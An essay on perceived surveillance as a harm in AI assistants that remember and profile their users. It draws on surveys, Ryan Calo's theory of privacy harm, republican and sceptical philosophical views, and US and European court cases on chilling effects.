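# Perceived surveillance as a harm in AI systems that model their users

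## What it means to be watched, or only to believe it

Perceived surveillance is a person's belief or feeling that they are being observed, recorded or profiled, whether or not they are. Researchers have studied it mostly in government monitoring, personalized advertising and smart home devices. It now matters for AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini too, because some of them carry information about a user from one conversation to the next and tailor their answers to it. People who think they are being watched sometimes stop asking, reading or saying things that the law allows. People disagree about whether that loss is a harm in itself, and about what the makers of an assistant owe to users who feel watched by it.

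A user wants to ask an AI assistant how soon after a risky encounter a syphilis test becomes reliable. The question is lawful, but last week the assistant referred to something she had typed a month earlier. She thinks it remembers what she types, so she closes the window without asking. Even if no employee ever reads her record, no advertiser buys it and no hacker steals it, she still doesn't have her answer, and she may take the test too early and trust an unreliable negative result.

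She is invented, but people do hesitate in this way. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most accepted the privacy risks in return for useful answers. They would not accept them for questions about abortion, and some also made exceptions for sexually transmitted infections or sexual orientation. Everyone in the sample had already asked a chatbot such questions, so the interviews leave out people who never started. Pew Research Center's much larger survey of 3,488 US adults, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (June 2026), found that 34% used chatbots for health, and 18% did so for information they were uncomfortable talking about. Among the health users, 26% would be "not too" or "not at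 all" comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. The report gives no such figure for people who don't use chatbots for health.

Part of an assistant's appeal is that nobody seems to be there. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025), the computer scientist Koustuv Saha argues that this appeal is fragile and that losing it would be a harm separate from any misuse of data. In one of Saha's studies, some participants posted less often, showed less emotion and chose more "appropriate" language after becoming aware that researchers were monitoring their social media. Social media posts already have an audience, so the effect on private questions to a chatbot could be smaller or larger.

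### Four terms

*The Validation of the Perceived Surveillance Scale* (Segijn, Opree and van Ooijen, 2022) tests a short questionnaire for perceived surveillance. People rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they feel that companies are "watching your every move", "checking up on you", "looking over your shoulder" and "entering your private space". None of the items mentions damage or worry, so the scale measures only the feeling of being watched. People may have that feeling when nobody is tracking them, or lack it when a company is.

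Online, the feeling of being watched usually comes from dataveillance, which *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) defines as the automated, continuous and unspecific collection, retention and analysis of digital traces by states and companies. It is unspecific in that nobody has to be suspected of anything, because collecting data is now cheap enough to do just in case.

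The feeling of being watched may lead to a chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful speech, reading or searching because they fear what may follow from being observed. The phrase comes from American constitutional law, where judges used it to describe how a law or a threat of punishment deters speech that nobody has forbidden. The term covers only legitimate behaviour, so a fraudster who gives up fraud because of surveillance does not count. The fear must also come from being observed. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this second condition to distinguish chilling effects from the "spiral of silence", an older theory in which people keep an opinion to themselves because they fear social isolation.

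Who is watching also matters. Segijn, Opree and Strycharz (2026), in *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale*, surveyed 415 people and found that corporate and government surveillance inhibit behaviour in ways that only partly overlap. An assistant can raise both fears at once, because a company holds the record and a government might demand it. Kaleva and colleagues' interviewees named government surveillance and commercial profiling together.

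The last term belongs to AI systems in particular. A user model is what a system stores or infers about a particular person and uses to shape its answers. It has three layers:

- **The current conversation.** If a user types that she is pregnant, later answers in the same chat can take account of it.
- **Stored memories.** These outlast the chat. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, reproduces a case in which a user wrote "I prefer work life balance" and the system saved the entry "User prefers work-life balance". The user had not asked it to.
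- **Inferred traits.** Here the user never stated the thing at all. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), describes a user who asked for bands similar to Nirvana, after which ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana.

The Nirvana entry was an inference that ended up as a stored memory, so the layers can overlap in practice, but they differ in how much control a user has. She chooses what to type in the conversation, and she can delete a stored memory if the product lists it. She has much less control over an inference. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. They found that participants knew a system could infer things they had never told it, but had no defence against this. One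 compared it to "running naked". Inference is therefore probably the layer most likely to make users censor themselves. Someone who fears that the assistant will keep a particular sentence can leave it out, but someone who fears what it might conclude from a whole pattern of questions doesn't know which question to drop, and may drop many.

### Profiled or not, believing it or not

Because belief and fact can come apart, there are four possible situations.

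| | The person believes it | The person does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **A system profiles the person** | A user notices that ChatGPT has saved a remark of hers, and keeps her next health question to herself | A user thinks, like one whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed, that memory ends with the chat, while the assistant saves details across chats |
| **No system profiles the person** | The owner of a smart device is sure that it listens in on conversations, an example that Segijn and colleagues give, and it does not | A reader looks up a symptom in a printed medical guide and thinks no more about it |

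The question of harm from perceived surveillance concerns people in the left-hand column. A person in the right-hand column may suffer other wrongs, such as a leak or a decision based on a false inference, but she does not hold back, because she doesn't think she is being watched. This is awkward for anyone whose only aim is to prevent chilling effects, because a company could meet that aim while profiling its users as thoroughly as it liked, provided they never found out.

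The clearest case is someone who wrongly believes their smart device is recording them. No record exists for anyone to misuse, so whatever the owner loses by talking less freely at home comes from the belief alone. Ryan Calo's proposal that feeling watched is itself a harm would cover this person too.

The ChatGPT user's case is easier to misjudge, because a profile of her exists and affects her whenever it changes an answer, even if nobody misuses it. She could reasonably think that it includes her health. According to a German news report, KIberblick's *Studie* (2026), 35% of the 80 ChatGPT users who gave researchers copies of their data had health details in memory. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts, and also put those questions to the underlying models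 without any user information. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user information, compared with 35% in people's own accounts. Personalization may not explain the whole gap, because a consumer app differs from a bare model in other ways. But the bare models' answers also became more varied when the researchers added a description of a made-up user, which suggests that personalization contributes. So a user who believes that the system is building a picture of her may be right, even if there has been no breach, sale or malice.

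The standard image of perceived surveillance is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard in the central tower is looking at them. Their sense of being watched governs their conduct, whether or not anyone is there.

### From a practice to a silence

Büchi and colleagues propose a chain of causes by which dataveillance, a practice most people never see, changes what they type. It begins when something makes the dataveillance noticeable, such as a news story about a data scandal or an advertisement that echoes an earlier search. With an assistant, the notice that it has updated its saved memory could do the same. The person then feels more watched and thinks it more likely that an act which leaves a trace will have bad consequences for her. The act seems like a worse idea than before, her intention to go through with it weakens, and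 she holds back.

The later steps come from the theory of planned behaviour, a general model in social psychology in which an intention depends on a person's attitude to the act, what she thinks others expect of her and whether she feels able to do it. Büchi and colleagues expect surveillance to enter mainly through attitude. Their example is a graduate student in the United States in the summer of 2020, when the president suspended the renewal of temporary work visas. The student wrote on Twitter of having wanted to comment on the news but having kept quiet for fear of harming an upcoming visa application, and added that "we should not have to think about these things". Commenting would have been a small, ordinary act, but the feared consequence was enormous. The student could not check whether the fear was justified, because it was unclear how officials use such online traces in visa decisions.

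The same paper extends the chain over time. After a scandal, people hold back sharply and then drift back towards their old habits, but perhaps not all the way. Each scandal would then lower the normal level of free communication by whatever was not recovered. With invented numbers, if the level starts at 100 and each of three scandals causes a permanent loss of 2, it settles at 94, though no single loss would look alarming. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and testing it would take years of repeated measurement.

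Feeling more watched does not always make people hold back. Some protect their data better and carry on as before, while others worry and share anyway. In an early 2026 poll by the health policy organization KFF, 77% of the American public were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had shared such information themselves. A survey of people's worries therefore cannot be used to measure their behaviour. Daoust Braun and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier studies as offering some evidence for chilling effects, though the effects tend to be small.

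The chain can also start without any actual surveillance. A false rumour about listening devices makes people feel more watched, just as a true report does, and the same steps follow.

### Chill and prudent caution

Holding back does not always harm the user. Someone who leaves a password out of a chat avoids a specific danger and loses nothing, because the password would not improve the answer. But a user who holds back the syphilis question loses something that would have helped her.

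Whether a chilling effect is a harm depends less on whether the fear is reasonable than on two other things: whether the act was worth doing, and whether a person should have to reckon with the feared consequence for doing it. The student with the visa application may have judged the risk correctly, and so may someone in a state that bans abortion who keeps a question about it away from a chatbot. A chilling effect is arguably worse when it is a rational response, because reassurance won't remove it. Büchi and colleagues apply a similar test to their own example. They would see no problem if the student had posted the comment, met with a strongly opposed reply and decided to stay out of such arguments in future. Disagreement is a proportionate result of speaking, unlike a profile that somebody compiles out of sight and later uses in another context.

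The two kinds of holding back look almost the same in data, since a company's logs contain neither the password a user kept back nor the question she never asked. Surveys can ask people what they held back, but the wording often covers both kinds. Büchi and colleagues put four statements to 1,202 Swiss internet users in late 2018 and early 2019. One read, in part, "therefore I am cautious in my online behavior", and a person who merely guards her card number could agree with that. Two others came closer to a chilling effect: 45% agreed that they did not always share their opinions online because the traces could harm them, and 20% said the same about looking up certain topics. But these statements include the word "because", so they rely on respondents to judge what caused their own behaviour, a weakness that Büchi and colleagues acknowledge. A 2014 Norwegian survey cited in the same paper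 also mixes the two kinds. In that survey, 28% had decided against a purchase, and 26% against signing an online petition, because they were unsure what would happen to the traces. Avoiding a dubious shop may be good sense, whereas leaving a petition unsigned means forgoing a political act.

Research on chatbots has the same difficulty. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed withheld bank card numbers from the assistant, and one withheld political views; the study classes both as protective strategies. OpenAI does not separate the two either. On a help page that *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reproduces, it advises ChatGPT users to avoid entering information they would not want remembered, and a user could follow that advice by leaving out a password or by never mentioning an illness.

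Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about 15 situations in which someone might ask a chatbot for advice on health or relationships. The LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used one in a given situation, though the estimate is imprecise enough that the true difference could be zero. Their concerns included privacy, but also flattery by chatbots and how relying on chatbots might affect their own thinking. Someone who stays away for the last two reasons is not being deterred by surveillance.

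To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to compare the same people with and without a reminder of surveillance, using questions that carry no security risk. The researcher would then have to find out whether they took their questions elsewhere. The user who wondered about the syphilis test loses only a little convenience if she calls a clinic instead, but she goes without the answer if she asks nobody.

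## Ryan Calo's proposal that feeling watched is itself a harm

Lawyers usually treat privacy harm as the result of a privacy violation, so they find it hard to classify the loss to a user who abandons her question about syphilis when nobody has misused what she typed. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), the American legal scholar Ryan Calo compared privacy harm to a burn. A doctor who recognizes a burn knows how to treat it and won't confuse it with heartburn. Calo wanted a definition that would similarly help people identify new privacy harms, even without an obvious culprit, and exclude injuries to other values. A ban on contraception, for example, arguably attacks liberty more than privacy.

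### Two kinds of privacy harm

Calo's subjective category is "the perception of unwanted observation", which covers the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that comes with believing that one is watched. He uses "observation" broadly, to include reading a report of someone's preferences and drawing conclusions about her from what one already knows. The definition therefore covers both a user who thinks an employee is reading her chats and one who thinks an assistant has worked out her illness from her questions. The observation must be unwanted, but the objection can be mild or strong.

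The objective category covers the use of information about a person against her in a way she did not expect or could not refuse. Identity theft is an example of unexpected use. Calo's example of coerced use is a case in which police drew a drunk-driving suspect's blood without his consent and it was then used as evidence against him. There is no objective harm if the person understood and agreed to the use, or if it did not disadvantage her.

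Calo compares subjective and objective privacy harm to assault and battery in personal injury law. Battery is unwanted physical contact, and assault is the apprehension of it. Either can happen without the other, as when someone ducks a punch or is struck in her sleep. Likewise, a person may dread a misuse of her information that never comes, or suffer one she didn't foresee. The analogy is imperfect, and Calo says only that subjective harm is "largely" a fear of objective harm. Embarrassment at being seen naked, for instance, seems to require no thought about consequences.

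Calo also suggests ranking subjective harms by multiplying how much a person minds being observed by how extensive they believe the observation is. People mind street cameras only slightly, perhaps two out of ten, but a city full of cameras that store and process their footage could bring the harm to eight out of ten. The figures are illustrative, and Calo gives no units for either quantity. Still, the idea shows why assistant memory could matter more than a single chat. A user who barely minds an assistant remembering any one remark may strongly mind it keeping two years of them.

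### Why nobody has to be looking

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, held that a computer does no privacy harm by collecting or processing information, because harm requires the information to reach a "sentient being". If Posner were right, a company could answer most privacy worries about an AI assistant by promising that no employee reads the chats.

Calo argues that neither objective nor subjective privacy harm requires a human observer. For the objective kind, he imagines police who ask a psychologist for her session notes and promise that no officer will look at them. Instead, software will search the notes for mentions of marijuana and send a ticket to each patient whose notes mention it. The absence of a human reader hardly helps the patients. For the subjective kind, he points to the panopticon, where inmates' belief that they may be watched affects them even when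 the tower is empty.

Calo then argues that privacy harm doesn't require a human to be involved at any stage, even in designing or running a system. On this view, a person with paranoid delusions who thinks he is under surveillance suffers privacy harm, and so does a believer who feels guilty because God is watching. Calo accepts this because someone hit by a falling branch has been hurt even though nobody wronged her, and he sees no reason to treat privacy differently.

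Calo's definition leaves unclear whether a chilling effect is a harm when the person feels little or no distress. The definition is about unwelcome states of mind, yet he also lists chilling effects among the harms that flow from the mere belief in being observed. The user with the syphilis question, for example, might feel nothing worse than a moment's caution before she closes the window.

### Three accounts of harm

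Philosophers often hold that an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If the user had not believed that the assistant remembers what she types, she would have had her answer. On this view, the belief harms her even if it is false. But whether it harms her also depends on what happens later. She would be better off for having kept her question to herself if she phoned a clinic instead and got a better answer, or if a hacker later published the company's records.

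The verdict also depends on what we compare her situation with. Suppose the company really does profile her. If we compare this with a case where it profiles her but she never suspects, her belief deprives her of the answer. If we compare it with a case where the company keeps no profile, the profiling deprives her of the answer, because it caused her belief. A company using the first comparison would try to change what users think, while one using the second would change what it collects.

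On an experiential account, harm consists of bad experiences, so distress is enough. A user who worries for a week about what the assistant has concluded has been harmed, even if she asked her question and got a good answer. This account is closest to the wording of Calo's definition, but it leaves out people who have adjusted. Someone who stopped telling assistants anything personal long ago, and no longer thinks about it, feels no distress, though she has probably given up more than the user who worries and asks anyway.

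An autonomy account deals better with a person who stops asking certain questions because she believes she is being recorded. It concerns what she is able to do and whether she can choose it for her own reasons, so the options she has given up count as a loss, however calmly she gave them up. Chilling effects therefore fit this account best, but false beliefs complicate it. If no system is recording her, she could have asked without leaving a trace all along, and she has lost only the ability to choose based on the facts. If a system is recording her, she has lost the option of asking without a trace, whether or not she knows it. Secret profiling can therefore count as wrong on an autonomy account, even though it does not on an experiential one.

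### The concealment objection

Secret profiling is the main difficulty for Calo's theory. Suppose that a company builds a detailed profile of a user without her suspecting it. She suffers no subjective harm, because she doesn't perceive that she is being observed. The company never uses the profile against her, so she suffers no objective harm either. Then an employee tells her about it. She thinks back over a year of late-night questions, feels sick and stops asking them. If the harm lies in her belief that she was observed, it began when the employee told her the truth. A company that cared only about preventing such harm should therefore have kept the profile better hidden, and should build assistants that use personal information without ever mentioning it.

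Calo accepts the first half of this argument. He discusses a Peeping Tom who secretly watches a woman in her sauna, and concludes that she suffers no privacy harm unless she finds out. Most people feel sure that she is harmed even if she never does. Calo suspects that they are confusing her point of view with their own, because they know about the man and can't help imagining the moment when she learns of him. To test this, he imagines an inventor whose telescope shows her every private detail of life on a distant planet, where she can never affect anyone. This doesn't bother him, even though the inventor sees as much as the Peeping Tom does.

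The telescope example supports Calo's argument less than he thinks. Unlike the peeper, the inventor can be certain that nobody will find out, but the two also differ in power. The peeper could follow the woman home, blackmail her or tell her neighbours, whereas the inventor has no power over the people she watches. If her watching seems harmless, this may be why. A company that holds a secret profile of its customers has power over them, as the peeper does.

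Calo disputes the second half of the argument, that honesty does the damage. He defends laws that make companies notify customers when someone has stolen their data. Notification can look like a "net evil", because a customer who never hears of the theft suffers neither kind of harm unless somebody uses the data. Calo grants that the notice is technically a cause of the customer's worry, but he thinks such laws can be worth having despite this subjective harm, because they also discourage carelessness and help people protect themselves.

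Defenders of his theory can add three replies, the first of which is that users may discover a secret profile. Calo cites *De May v. Roberts*, an 1881 Michigan case in which a woman gave birth in front of a man she took to be the doctor's assistant. Her distress came later, when she learned that he was an untrained acquaintance of the doctor. A hidden profile can also be exposed, through a leak, a former employee or an answer that reveals too much, and the user may then feel deceived as well as watched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that telling users at the outset causes each of them one unit of distress, while discovering a secret profile causes ten. Secrecy is then worse than telling them if the chance of discovery is one in five, since it causes two units on average, but better if the chance is one in twenty, since it causes only half a unit. The reply therefore fails against a company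 that is good at keeping secrets. It also does not show that an undiscovered profile harms anyone, because Calo himself insists that a risk of harm is no more a harm than "a chance of a burn is a burn".

A better reply is that deceiving someone can wrong her without harming her. Calo separates privacy harms from privacy violations, and he holds that an undiscovered peeper commits a violation without causing a harm. A company that lets a user confide under a false impression of what it keeps has arguably wronged her in a similar way, since she might have chosen differently had she known. Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove apply this idea to lawsuits in *Privacy Harms* (2022). They want courts to recognize more types of privacy harm, but they also argue that many suits should not require harm at all, because it is irrelevant to the suit's purpose. If a suit is meant to deter secret profiling,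 for example, it makes little sense to excuse the company because its victims never noticed.

The third reply is to keep counting objective harm. A user can't anticipate the use of a profile she doesn't know exists, so any use of it against her meets Calo's definition. He gives an example from Gmail, which at the time scanned messages to choose advertisements. If someone emailed a Gmail user offering to sell a bicycle, Google might place advertisements for other bicycles beside the offer. Calo says the harm may be negligible but doesn't rule it out. An assistant that used a hidden profile to steer a user towards a more expensive product would harm her more clearly. She would have trouble detecting it, because she would never see the answer she would have got without the profile.

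These replies show that a company should not hide its profiling just to spare people's feelings, but they don't show that a well-hidden profile harms a user if the company never uses it against her. Anyone who thinks it does needs an account in which she can be harmed without believing she is being watched.

### Domination as the rival explanation

The republican tradition in political philosophy offers such an account. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, argues that people are unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave can act as they wish only as long as the master allows it. *Being Free Feeling Free*, an essay on race, gender and domination, describes how people in this position try to anticipate the master's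 wishes, ingratiate themselves and lower their ambitions.

Andrew Roberts (2015) argues in *A republican account of the value of privacy* that domination can explain the value of privacy in three situations where a person has lost it. In the first, somebody interferes with the person as a result. In the second, nobody interferes but the person knows about the loss. In the third, nobody interferes and the person doesn't know about the loss. In *How to be free when the state is watching* (2024), Debora Horňanová compares liberal and republican views of mass surveillance and also favors the republican one, finding that it better captures how surveillance reduces freedom.

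On the republican view, the company that runs an assistant wrongs the user by having power over her, and her feeling of being watched is only a symptom. The company could later sell her profile or use it for something new, and she would have no say. When she holds back her question, she behaves like the slave who tries to guess what the master wants.

Calo and the republicans agree that a user is harmed when she knows that a company profiles her and minds it, though they explain the harm differently. They disagree when what the user believes doesn't match the facts. If a company profiles her secretly, Calo finds no harm until somebody uses the profile against her or she learns of it. On Roberts's account, she is already less free, because her choices depend on the goodwill of people who know things about her. If an owner wrongly thinks that his smart speaker records him, he suffers a harm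 on Calo's theory, but on the republican view nobody dominates him through a recording, since there isn't one.

That last verdict needs a qualification, because a manufacturer that could switch on the recording through a software update, without asking anyone, already has unchecked power over the owner. He is mistaken about what the device is doing, but he is right that the manufacturer has power over him. Something is then wrong on both the republican view and Calo's theory, and the two differ only where nobody has the power that the person fears, as with a delusion. *Being Free Feeling Free* discusses a related problem, the fear of attack that many women and members of racial minorities live with. Such a fear can extend well beyond any particular person who has power over them, so domination may not fully explain their unfreedom, though the essay calls that explanation tempting.

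The republican view also has difficulties. If the slave is unfree because of the constant effort to please, then a person who doesn't know she has a master ought to count as free, since she makes no such effort. To cover secret profiling, republicans must say that the power itself makes her unfree and that the effort is only its usual result. But many people have some power over us through what they know, including doctors, neighbours and former lovers. Republicans can answer that they object only to *unchecked* power. A doctor faces professional rules and lawsuits, and a company might face outside audits or an enforceable right to deletion. The theory doesn't settle the hard question of how strong such checks must be.

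Feeling watched can itself help keep the watcher's power unchecked, even if the feeling is partly mistaken. In the thesis *Privacy in the republic*, Roberts argues that privacy also protects self-government, through which republicans think citizens secure their freedom. People who keep their political opinions to themselves because they feel watched are less able to demand limits on whoever is watching.

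For an assistant, the two harms need different remedies. Convincing reassurance would cure the subjective harm while leaving domination unchanged. A firm limit on what a company can do would reduce domination, but it wouldn't ease the fear of a user who has never heard of the limit. It seems reasonable to count both the company's power and the user's fear as harms, because each can do damage without the other.

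### Sceptics about privacy without a reader

Some philosophers who worry about surveillance deny that anyone loses privacy when a machine merely collects information. Kevin Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, imagines someone who leaves a diary in a café and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. If the stranger kept it shut, Macnish argues, the owner temporarily lost control of the diary but lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, a spy agency that stores emails nobody opens has not yet violated anyone's privacy.

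Macnish doesn't conclude that collection is harmless. In another version of the story, the owner is a public figure, and the stranger pretends to have read the diary and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. Her bluff does the same damage as real blackmail would, except that she hasn't read the diary. Macnish thinks this is worse for the owner than if a stranger had secretly read the diary and done nothing further. So harm can depend on what the victim believes, whether or not it is true, which is close to Calo's position. The main difference is that Calo would call the victim's fear a privacy harm, whereas Macnish sees it as damage to her security.

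Macnish adds that the incentives change when the stranger gets the diary. While the owner has it, he decides whether to reveal its contents, and he suffers if that goes badly. Once the stranger has it, she decides, and she could profit while he still suffers the consequences. His vulnerability is therefore real as well as felt. This makes it rational to fear someone who holds a record even before they have done anything, and it brings Macnish close to the republicans.

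Peter Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, is more sceptical. Königs imagines a democracy that collects data about everyone but has perfect safeguards: no official can look at the data improperly, nobody can leak it, and the state will use it only to enforce just laws. Königs thinks citizens should welcome this system because it makes them safer without any downside. Königs admits to still feeling uneasy about it, but suggests that the unease comes from experience with real surveillance systems, which lack such safeguards. If so, collecting data is objectionable only because of what may follow from it.

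This is a good argument against treating unease as proof that a system is wrong. It is less effective against Calo, because the subjective harm he describes doesn't have to be rational. If citizens of the perfect democracy still feel watched and still hold back lawful questions, they are harmed in a way that Königs leaves out. The argument doesn't refute the republicans either. They object to unchecked power, and Königs removes it by giving the imaginary state "unrealistically robust checks and balances" of a kind that no company running an assistant can promise.

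Königs treats two kinds of unease differently. Königs thinks that a human official who reads someone's mail harms her even if nothing further can come of it, and suggests taking people's embarrassment and humiliation at face value. When a machine stores the mail, Königs explains the unease away. The only difference between the cases is whether the information is in somebody's mind, and Königs concedes that a critic could challenge treating them differently. Macnish left automated analysis as an open question in 2018. Following later work by Macnish, Königs holds that access by a machine differs from access by a person because the machine lacks "semantic understanding". This is harder to claim of an AI assistant that discusses a user's illness with her than of software that searches for keywords.

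In Stanford Law School's interview *David Sklansky*, the law professor argues that courts and scholars have concentrated too much on personal information, and that privacy is about much more than controlling its flow. This criticism could apply to Calo, because he describes both of his categories as a loss of control over personal information. Someone who feels that a device has entered her private space may miss solitude even if the device learned nothing new.

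*Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) criticizes the widely used classifications of privacy harms by Solove and by Citron and Solove for starting from the law. Both grew out of American case law, and the paper cites research showing that people experience privacy harms very differently. Calo took his analogy from the same body of law, but he at least begins with how the person feels.

Calo explains why the losses caused by feeling watched would count as a harm, but he does not show how common or how large they are. He supports the claim that people need time unobserved mainly with other scholars' arguments and with dystopian novels such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also cites a few psychological experiments on how people react to cameras and images of eyes, but these measure brief reactions and not whether anyone's life became more restricted.

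### Who answers for a false belief?

Because Calo separates harm from wrongdoing, he can say that a person with delusions suffers a privacy harm without blaming anybody for it. He notes that such harms may give no grounds for a lawsuit, just as nobody can sue the tectonic plates over an earthquake. His analogy with assault makes the same separation. The definition of assault he cites requires that the other person intended to cause contact or the fear of it, so the victim's fear alone isn't enough. If a passer-by flinches when a stranger raises an arm to hail a taxi, the stranger hasn't committed assault, even though the fear is real.

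Intention is too narrow a test for companies, however, because they can also cause false beliefs through carelessness. A more useful test is who gave the person grounds for the belief and who could have corrected it. The bluffing blackmailer is fully responsible because she created the false belief on purpose. If a company's assistant mentions an old remark without explaining where it came from, and a user reasonably but wrongly concludes that it has kept everything she ever typed, the company bears much of the responsibility. It chose the design and could easily have explained it.

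Vague policies have a similar effect. Macnish argues that a person who can't find out whether someone has accessed her information will sensibly act as if they had. Her caution is reasonable even if it turns out to have been unnecessary, and the company could have let her check.

A company is less responsible for users' fear that its assistant reports them to their employers if the fear comes from a rumour the company did nothing to encourage. It may still have a duty to correct the rumour once it knows that users are avoiding health questions because of it, since the company has facts that they lack. If a user has seen clear evidence that the rumour is false and still believes it, the company has done what it can, and it would be unfair to make it remove a useful memory feature for everyone because of her. She still has no answer to her health question, though, and a clinic or a printed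 guide may help her more than another assurance from the company.

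## How courts have treated the fear of being watched

A person who has stopped asking questions because she thinks someone is watching may want a court to end the surveillance. She must first show that the court should hear her case, before it considers whether the surveillance is lawful. American and European courts differ sharply on whether she can do this by pointing only to the existence of the surveillance and her fear of it. In the main American cases, even a reasonable fear was not enough, while complainants in the main European cases didn't have to prove that they were afraid.

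### The American cases

In 1967 the US Army sent troops to Detroit to help local authorities deal with riots, and afterwards decided it needed better information for such missions. Its intelligence branch began collecting reports on public activities that might lead to disorder and kept them in a computer data bank in Maryland. Most of the material came from newspapers and other publications, and some from agents who attended public meetings and noted who spoke. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the mere existence of this system discouraged them from speaking and meeting freely.

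The justices rejected the case five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" could not take the place of "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". Ryan Calo later used the same terms, subjective and objective, for his categories of privacy harm, but he counts both as harm. The Court had protected people from chilling effects before, but only where the government regulated, forbade or demanded something. In one earlier case, the Post Office made people request certain political mail in writing, item by item, whereas the Army had demanded nothing of the people suing it.

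The plaintiffs' lawyer had also weakened their case by admitting that they were "not people, obviously, who are cowed and chilled". He said they were speaking for millions of less courageous Americans. Burger replied that people may sue only over their own injuries. This rule makes it hard to sue over being silenced by surveillance, because people who really have been silenced are unlikely to put their names to a lawsuit against the Army, and people bold enough to sue will struggle to show that they are afraid.

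The justices disagreed partly about the facts. Burger relied on a lower court's remark that a good newspaper reporter could have gathered the same information. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, pointed to allegations that the Army had used undercover agents, cameras and listening devices, and had kept files on almost every activist group in the country. He called the objection to hearing the case "too transparent for serious argument".

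The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2013, had a better claim to have changed their behaviour. A 2008 law allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing that each target was probably a foreign agent. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued on the day the law was enacted. Some regularly spoke to former detainees or to the relatives of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. They said they now avoided some calls and emails, spoke in generalities or had to travel to talk in person.

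Justice Samuel Alito, writing for another majority of five, held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A future injury had to be "certainly impending", and he listed five things that would have to happen before anyone intercepted the plaintiffs' conversations. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations in the process. If each step independently had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be about one in three, though the opinion includes no such calculation.

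However, the steps were probably not independent, because a government that wants to hear a terrorism suspect's associates has a reason to carry out each step. Justice Stephen Breyer stressed this motive in his dissent. He also noted that, according to one plaintiff, a lawyer, the government had already used an older law to intercept some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving a single client. Breyer thought further interception was about as likely as most things that common sense tells us will happen.

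The plaintiffs argued that their precautions already burdened them, whether or not anyone was listening. A lower court had accepted this argument, provided their fear was not "fanciful, paranoid, or otherwise unreasonable", but Alito rejected it. He wrote that people "cannot manufacture standing" by harming themselves over a danger that may never arrive, or else anyone could get into court for the price of a plane ticket. He acknowledged in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, but thought the plaintiffs fell short of that too.

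In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the requirement of a real injury to a case against a company. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, offered to check the names of businesses' customers against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, comparing only first and last names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer refused to sell to him because his name was on a "terrorist list". Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, under a law that entitled consumers to damages for certain violations.

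TransUnion had sent reports with the alert to businesses in 1,853 of these cases during the period at issue. Those people could sue over the inaccurate files, but the other 6,332 could not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the second group to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He wrote that a plaintiff needed a "concrete" harm, and that a harm that was not physical or financial should closely resemble one that American courts had traditionally recognized. His examples included damage to reputation and "intrusion upon seclusion", which roughly means prying into someone's private affairs. Kavanaugh relied on an earlier decision that let courts turn people away even when Congress had given them a right to sue. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of the ruling, calls that earlier decision a "vague, confusing jumble".

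In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could itself count as a concrete harm. The 6,332 class members whose credit files had not been sent to third parties couldn't rely on this possibility, because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts in their files. Under this ruling and *Clapper*, people who don't know they are being profiled have no distress to claim, and if they find out and change their habits, a court may say they inflicted the loss on themselves.

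### The European cases

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a 1968 law that let the authorities open letters and listen to telephone calls, sometimes without ever telling the person concerned. The German government assured the European Court of Human Rights that it had never used these powers against any of the five. The court heard their complaint anyway, because they had to show only that the law could be applied to them. It held that the law created a "menace of surveillance" for everyone to whom it could be applied, and that this menace necessarily affected people's freedom to communicate. The law therefore interfered with the right to private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The lawyers still lost, because the court found the interference justified and the safeguards adequate.

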